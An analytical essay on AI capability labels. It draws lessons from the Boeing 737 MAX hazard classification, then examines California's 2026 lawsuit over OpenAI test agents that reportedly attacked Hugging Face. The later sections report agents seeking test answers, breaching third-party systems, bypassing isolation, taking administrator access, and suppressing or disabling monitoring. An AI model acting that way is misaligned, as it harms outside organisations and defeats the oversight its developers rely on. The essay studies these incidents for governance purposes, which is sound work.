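OpenAI could decide what its High label required because nobody outside the company had to approve its interpretation. Aircraft makers also classify their own systems by how much harm a failure could do, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused a system that Boeing had placed in a fairly mild hazard category to push the nose down.

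The case is unusually well documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reviewed Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The harshest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote from interviews and internal company records.

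### The severity scale

A hazard classification is the severity category that a maker gives to a possible failure. The maker bases the category on what the failure would do to the plane and its crew, and the category determines how rare the failure has to be. The last column below applies each limit to an imaginary fleet that flies a million hours a year.

| Category | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Most the fleet should see |
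| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No calculation needed | No set number |
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a year |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the plane | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 years |

FAA guidance also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable the part is. Even a sensor that fails once in ten billion hours needs a backup if its failure could bring down the plane.

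These categories are more binding than most AI labels because engineers can look up what "major" requires, and the FAA can refuse to certify a plane that doesn't meet those requirements.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the plane was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

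Boeing classified MCAS activating when it shouldn't as a major failure in normal flight, including when MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. According to the NTSB, Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the movement, could correct it with the ordinary controls, and would switch off the stabiliser's motor if the movement continued.

This reasoning depended on how fast the pilots reacted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had allowed them four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

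The category therefore depended on how quickly pilots responded as well as on MCAS itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the failure in a simulator, at least six seconds longer than Boeing had assumed. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", two categories above the one Boeing had assigned.

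Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the fault that would cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also shakes the captain's control column to warn of a stall and triggers warnings that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response.

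Boeing's four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure and traced the three-second part of it to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

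Three crews faced the failure in airline service:

- On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same fault. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what was going on and told the crew how to stop it. They landed safely.
- On the flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time until the last few inputs, which they did not fully correct.
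- The Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have switched off the motor, but the plane was already badly out of balance. The flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated again.

The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed, though it stressed that it was not judging the pilots' actions. One of the three flights landed, but it carried an extra pilot, which most flights do not. Its landing is therefore weak support for the "major" classification, which was supposed to hold for ordinary crews.

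### Why one sensor was enough

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure would have prohibited this design. Boeing classified it as major, which allowed the design as long as the fault was rare enough, so the pilots were in effect the second safeguard against a sensor fault.

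The category set a minimum, and Boeing could have done more, such as having MCAS compare the two sensors or limiting how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that Boeing instructed its own engineers to try to remove a hazard, or to limit it through design or warnings, before relying on pilots.

Boeing did put the failure in the hazardous category for more extreme flight conditions, which should have meant a limit of 1 in 10 million. But its engineers assumed that the plane would be in those conditions only one-thousandth of the time and multiplied the two probabilities:

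1 in 10,000 (the failure) × 1 in 1,000 (the conditions) = 1 in 10 million

On this calculation, the failure could happen once in 10,000 hours, ten times as often as the major category allows, so the stricter category did not require a more reliable system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it was not a standard way to show that a system was reliable enough.

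Boeing also missed the fault when it analysed combinations of failures. It studied the worst case, in which one angle sensor stops working while the other gives a false reading, but not a false reading from one sensor alone. It did not update the analysis after adding MCAS because it had already rated the worst case catastrophic, the top category.

If each sensor failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The case Boeing left out would then be roughly 100,000 times as likely as the one it studied.

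### When Boeing extended the system

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In flight tests the plane also handled poorly as it approached a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. In a letter introducing the Joint Authorities Technical Review, its chairman wrote that the change turned a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one.

Boeing rechecked the category by having its pilots try the new version in a simulator, and it again classified the failure as major. But the test rested on the same assumptions about pilots, so it was likely to produce the same result.

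Boeing's written safety analysis covered Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing didn't update the analysis because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures in the software after Revision C.

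On the two flights that crashed, the first unwanted stabiliser movements lasted ten and nine seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, each moved the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees, more than twice what Boeing expected a pilot to face. Boeing also assumed that several activations would be no worse than one because the crew would fully correct each of them. If a crew corrects only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, four activations leave the stabiliser 2 degrees out of position.

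### What the FAA knew

Boeing had briefed some FAA staff on MCAS, but the descriptions were scattered across documents that went to different groups. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from Boeing's submissions which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing also didn't update the certification plans to mention that MCAS could operate at low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard classifications, too late to influence the design.

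Some of this was deliberate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It cites an internal email from June 2013 about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, speed trim, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2016, an employee with the same authority raised a concern about repeated MCAS activations and faulty sensor data, but Boeing did not pass it on to the FAA.

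The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Most countries' regulators delegate some certification work to manufacturers, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to the practice itself. But Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too.

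The FAA had the power to refuse a certificate but lacked the information to use that power well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely for the decision to rely on a single sensor, which an experienced engineer would probably have questioned. It is less clear that the FAA would have challenged the hazard category, since the assumption behind it came from the FAA's own guidance.

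### The training category and the manuals

A second category determined what pilots would learn about the plane. The FAA grades the differences between related aircraft by how much training a pilot needs to move from one to the other. At level B, a pilot can train on a computer instead of in a simulator. Boeing wanted a level B rating for the MAX, which would make the plane cheaper for airlines that already flew the 737.

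The FAA worried that many small changes might together require more than level B training. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing replied that there was no precedent for this and that the guidance did not require considering the combined effect. The FAA accepted the reply on 26 January 2016, about two months before Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from its draft operating manual in early 2016, around the time of the extension. There was no formal process for agreeing on such a deletion, and the FAA did not have to approve that manual. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS, and most pilots did not know it existed.

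Pilots already knew a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but it fits a stabiliser that moves continuously. MCAS moved the stabiliser for several seconds, stopped when the pilots corrected it, and then started again, which is harder to recognise. This weakens a possible defence of the deletion, that pilots could follow the procedure without knowing the cause of the problem.

Boeing could classify the failure as major only if pilots reacted quickly and correctly, but its push for level B training gave it a reason to tell them less about the failure.

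Giving pilots instructions later did not make up for the weak design. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off, but the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed four months later.

### What changed afterwards

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. Air101 (2019), an aviation news site, reported the FAA's description of the new design that September. MCAS would not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and after activating once, it could activate again only if the problem had gone away completely. The sensors had differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the new design would have kept MCAS from activating on either.

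The FAA treated the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the central faults, listing them as the first two safety issues in its review of the plane's return to service (FAA, 2021). It also set up a panel of independent experts to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves an airliner's flight controls without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. Flight manuals must describe these systems. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the related safety findings.

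The disclosure duty applies to what the system does, regardless of its severity category, so it would have covered MCAS even as a major hazard. This may be the most useful of the reforms for anyone drafting AI rules, because a company can dispute whether a failure is major or hazardous more easily than whether its software moves the tail.

The FAA took much longer to update its rule on system safety. A working group recommended the update in 2001, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric" guidance. The FAA finished the update in August 2024, adding the severity categories and the ban on single catastrophic faults to the rule.

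### How far the comparison applies to AI

Writers on AI governance, including Koessler and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues, often treat aviation as a model. Boeing put the MCAS failure in a category below catastrophic, so it never had to meet the industry's limit for catastrophic failures, and the MAX does not show that this limit was wrong.

Aviation also had most of what AI governance lacks: categories shared by every manufacturer, decades of data on failures, and a regulator that could keep a plane from flying. AI companies define their thresholds differently from one another, and no American authority has to approve their labels. Self-assigned categories can fail badly even with aviation's advantages, so they can certainly fail in AI.

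Outside approval can still be useful. The MAX drew investigations because it went wrong, and the many classifications that worked did not get the same attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported a worldwide rate of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and gave the FAA's certification process much of the credit. The MAX is better evidence against approval by a regulator that does not see the design or that shares the manufacturer's mistaken assumptions than against outside approval in general. Penalties such as Europe's fines for misclassifying to evade the rules help only if an authority discovers the misclassification.

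A hazard classification covers a particular failure in a known design, so engineers can trace a false reading from the sensor to the tail, whereas a capability label covers what a general-purpose model could do for many different people, including uses its developer has not thought of. Nobody can list every way such a model might cause harm, and there is no equivalent of the flight hour for measuring how often it fails.

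That difference favours AI labels in one respect. Boeing counted on the pilots when it chose the hazard category, so a mistake about the pilots made the category wrong. OpenAI tests for High with a version of the model that almost never refuses, which keeps most assumptions about safeguards out of the label. But the company can make the same mistake when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose an AI agent can delete a customer's files in three seconds, and its developer relies on an employee who reads alerts and usually responds within five minutes. The label may be correct, but the safeguard would be too slow.

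AI systems also change more often than aircraft. A developer may give a model new tools or let it run for longer after assigning the label, much as Boeing extended MCAS after analysing it. OpenAI's rule that some new deployments need fresh capability tests is sensible, but Boeing repeated its simulator test and reached the same wrong conclusion. When developers retest a model, they also need to check the assumptions behind the earlier test, preferably with people who did not make them.

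The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA re-examine every major hazard that depended mainly on the crew's actions, to see whether any might actually be catastrophic. A short-staffed AI regulator could adapt this recommendation by starting with the models that developers had placed just below a threshold, and with safeguards that work only if a person reacts in time.

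## Duties that arose without a label after the Hugging Face attack

Some duties apply to a developer whichever category it chooses, even if it chooses none. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

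### What the labels required during the test

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* notes that OpenAI has described the unreleased model only as an "even more capable pre-release model", which doesn't show what label it had in July. It may not have had one, because OpenAI uses hacking tests to decide on a label and new models often go through those tests without one.

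For Sol, at least, the duties under the Preparedness Framework are clear enough to compare with what happened:

| Safeguard for a High cyber model | When OpenAI must have it | What is known about July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security controls against theft and unauthorised access | During development and after release | The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which doesn't establish that a required control was missing |
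| Safeguards against misuse | Before external release | The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves these out or removes them when it experiments with models |
| Safeguards against misalignment | For large-scale internal deployment, and on OpenAI's reading only if the model is also highly autonomous | OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, but a test may not count as deployment |

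The admission in the last row comes from NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It is the best evidence that a safeguard was missing, but it doesn't show that the High label required that safeguard during a test.

If the unreleased model was Critical, OpenAI should have halted its development until a Critical standard existed. But OpenAI did not say until 7 August, after the attack, that any of its models might be Critical, and nothing public shows that it had reached that conclusion about this model in July.

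The state complains that misuse safeguards were missing. Removing a model's refusals is good practice when testing its hacking ability, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But without refusals, only the test environment and the people watching it can prevent harm. The High label required the least from OpenAI during this testing, when the model had the fewest protections of its own.

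### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 has a duty to report serious incidents that applies to frontier models with any label or none. The statute calls them critical safety incidents and recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
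- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

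The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside these rules. That is almost certainly true for the first three kinds of incident, because nobody has reported an injury and a breach of five datasets falls far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophic risk.

Whether the attack fits the fourth kind is less clear. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would subvert its own controls, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. That hundreds of agents attacked a real company without being instructed to is also some evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But the state would have difficulty showing that the agents were "deceptive",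 because an agent that finds a hole in a barrier and goes through it has subverted a control but has not necessarily deceived anyone. Politico's conclusion is probably correct, though a court could disagree if the agents had hidden what they were doing from OpenAI.

A later disclosure fits the definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The company was using these agents internally, and suppressing an alert is much closer to deception. The state would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests.

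OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Even if the duty had applied and OpenAI had discovered the attack that same day, it would have had until 5 August to tell the state. So the law would have done little to speed up disclosure, although a confidential report might have contained more detail than a public statement.

The deadline is also weak because it runs from discovery. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A developer that barely watches its agents may therefore have to report later than one that watches them closely, possibly not until a victim calls.

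### The amendments OpenAI asked for

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

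According to The Next Web, OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and put its confidential information at risk. The duty would depend on what a model does, so no committee would first have to determine that the model was High. The 2020 aircraft law similarly requires disclosure of any system that moves the flight controls by itself.

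The definition covers less than it appears to. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a separate suit by four non-profits, lists several incidents from this year involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table compares three of these incidents, and two from the state's complaint, with SB 53 and OpenAI's proposal. The table's verdicts are conditional on the allegations being true.

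| Alleged incident | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Serious incident under OpenAI's proposal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents attack Hugging Face and reach customer datasets | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent gets into an Australian government health database | Probably not | Yes |
| Agents gain administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | Only if they used deception and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | No, because no third party is involved |
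| An agent sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | Probably not | No, because it bypasses no security control |
| An agent gets past a paywall to Georgia's vote-count data | Probably not | Doubtful, because data on sale may not be confidential |

The proposal would have closed the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but it would have left some related gaps open. The most worrying omission is the third row, because agents that can take over their developer's systems may be able to switch off the monitoring that every other report depends on. OpenAI's separate request for stronger internal security would have helped prevent such an incident, but would not have made it count as a serious incident.

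Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over the GPT-5.3-Codex release, welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Business Insider's Pranav Dixit took a more cynical view, that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both views can be true, and neither is a reason to reject the amendment. OpenAI made the request with only days left in the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

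### California's two claims

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. A subpoena creates a duty to give the state information even if the developer has assigned no capability label and none of SB 53's four kinds of incident has occurred. The suit followed less than seven weeks later. It alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and both claims are untested.

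The unfair-competition claim is the more conventional one. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without authorisation.

The state also says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy isn't automatically illegal, but it can help the state in two ways. If OpenAI told people that it followed a policy, evidence that it didn't would show that the statement was misleading. And if OpenAI wrote down a precaution, it can hardly argue that the precaution was impractical or that nobody could have thought of it. SB 53's duty to comply wouldn't cover an unpublished policy on how to run a hacking test, but the policy could still be evidence in this suit.

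For the public nuisance claim, the state has to show that OpenAI interfered with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Nuisance law traditionally covers problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. According to the International Business Times UK, California argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people who use the internet outweighs its social value. OpenAI could answer that its agents attacked particular organisations, which can bring their own suits, and that a risk of future attacks doesn't yet interfere with anyone's rights. Against that, the state alleges a pattern of incidents and says that almost any system connected to the internet could be next. But it is asking a court to extend nuisance law beyond its traditional uses, so this is probably the weaker of the two claims.

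The pattern rests largely on what OpenAI told investigators. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. That would leave at least 54 undisclosed. OpenAI reported these as losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. Since few of them are likely to have injured anyone, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of them either.

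California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its efforts to learn more. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### What the state could win

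Besides court orders and the surrender of profits, the state wants OpenAI to return any money or property it improperly obtained. It also seeks the penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. How much this comes to depends on what a court counts as one violation:

- If each of 80 incidents is one violation by both defendants, the total is 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.
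- If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counts separately, it is $3.5 million.
- If each person whom OpenAI misled counts separately, a million people would bring it to $5 billion.

The last figure is unlikely because judges have considerable discretion over how to count and need not order an enormous sum. The first two would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

A court order could matter far more, because it would bind OpenAI whatever the company later did to its framework, and breaking it could put OpenAI in contempt of court. According to Engadget, the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure its test environments. A judge could therefore require redundant safeguards for a test where OpenAI's own High label may have required very few. But the judge would have to decide what monitoring is adequate, with much less expertise than OpenAI has.

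An earlier agreement with the state may also be relevant. In September 2025, while Bonta and Delaware's attorney general were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, they wrote to OpenAI about their serious concerns with ChatGPT's safety. Bonta was willing at the time to let OpenAI choose the methods. "We leave it to them for the how," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

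When he cleared the plan later that year, he signed a binding agreement with security commitments. One was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a trade site's summary of Politico's reporting. A duty to review each model doesn't depend on a label. If the committee never reviewed the unreleased model, the state might have a simpler case for breach of the agreement than for nuisance, provided "each model" includes models still under test. In the current suit, the agreement would be more useful as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

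### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, including through detailed technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. That is hard to reconcile with the state's account of its subpoenas, and a court may have to examine what OpenAI handed over.

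The complaint about being singled out has some basis. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked into places they shouldn't have. Johnson adds that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier companies control models under test mostly by having other AI systems watch them or by instructing them to behave. If OpenAI's precautions were typical of the industry, that would be relevant to whether they were reasonable.

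Common industry practice would not settle whether a developer was negligent. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Most tugs did not carry suitable radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to monitoring AI agents during hacking tests.

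Bonta repeated the accusations in his 22 November newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The newsletter is not a court filing and adds no evidence.

### What a label proves

The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". A High label is natural evidence of that knowledge. By treating Sol as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI at least acknowledged that it could not rule out the model removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It would have difficulty arguing in court that it had no idea Sol could break into another company.

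But a developer can know that a model is able to hack without knowing that it will attack a target nobody chose. The label doesn't cover the model's inclinations or the strength of the test environment, so the state needs other evidence of both. It alleges, for example, that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task.

OpenAI's later statements could help the state more with any future incident than with this one, because after making them the company can't plausibly call a second attack unforeseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company as calling the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI also said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls.

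If harm was foreseeable, the developer had to take precautions, but foreseeability doesn't determine which ones. In a negligence case, the court decides the required level of precaution, called the standard of care, by weighing the likely harm against the burden of preventing it. In a nuisance case, the court similarly weighs harm against social value. The developer's framework is relevant in either case, but it doesn't bind the court.

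For example, a framework might require no special protection for a model labeled High during internal tests. A developer could comply with that framework and still be careless if it ran a hacking test on a machine connected to its office network when it could have disconnected the machine in ten minutes. Another developer might promise three barriers but build only two, both very good. It would have broken its promise, and perhaps violated SB 53, but a court could still find that it took reasonable care.

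A low label is therefore no safe harbour, since a court can look past it to what the staff knew:

| Label | What the developer knew | Containment during tests | Likely position in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | The model could hack well | Strong | The label shows knowledge, but the containment shows care |
| High | The model could hack well | Weak | Worst, because the developer identified the danger and did little about it |
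| None | Scores and staff warnings pointed to High | Weak | Nearly as bad, and the missing label may look deliberate |
| None | Careful tests found little ability | Ordinary | Best chance of arguing that nobody could have foreseen an attack |

### Whether this discourages candid labels

A developer's lawyers may advise it not to assign a label that could become evidence against it. The non-profits' suit shows that this worry is realistic, because much of its introduction consists of the companies' own warnings. The suit seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's filing for a public share offering, in which the company said that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance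 industry to cover.

The share-offering example also shows why it is hard for a developer to stay silent. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could not have left the danger out. Dropping labels also would not remove the test scores, internal messages and employees' memories that a court could ask for. OpenAI's 27 public disclosures may have given the state some material, but the state puts more emphasis on the incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed.

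Whether labelling pays depends on what happens after the label and on whether the underlying evidence would come out anyway. In the invented figures below, a developer faces a $200 million judgment if its agents cause a serious accident and it loses in court. The figures assume that a label makes losing more likely but that the safeguards it triggers make an accident less likely.

| What the developer does | Yearly chance of an accident | Chance of losing in court | Expected yearly cost |
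| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels the model and adds safeguards | 2% | 50% | $2 million |
| Labels the model but adds nothing | 5% | 80% | $8 million |
| Doesn't label it, and the test results stay hidden | 5% | 40% | $4 million |
| Doesn't label it, and the test results come out | 5% | 85% | $8.5 million |

On these numbers, liability punishes a developer that labels a model and then does nothing, as it should. A developer that acts on its label does better than one that stays quiet. But the table leaves out the cost of the safeguards. If they cost $5 million a year, labelling a model and acting on the label costs $7 million in total. A developer that expects its results to stay hidden would then save $3 million by saying nothing, while one that expects them to come out would still do better to label. Whistleblower protection and the state's power to demand documents therefore make candid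 labels more likely and violations easier to prove.

The worry is more serious for precautionary labels, because a developer that is unsure whether its model has a dangerous ability can choose not to look further, while one that has proof will have trouble hiding it. If assigning High "just in case" creates a damaging document, the unsure developer has a reason to run fewer tests.

In California, a plaintiff generally can't use safety improvements a company made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. Without this rule, companies might be afraid to fix hazards. Legislators could protect precautionary labels in a similar way, by stopping plaintiffs from using a label as proof that the developer knew its model was dangerous. Plaintiffs could still use the test results behind the label.

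A blanket rule would go too far because it would also protect a developer that labelled its model High and then tested it with hardly any containment. A better rule would protect the label only if the developer had its promised safeguards in place when the accident happened, and would require the developer to prove this.
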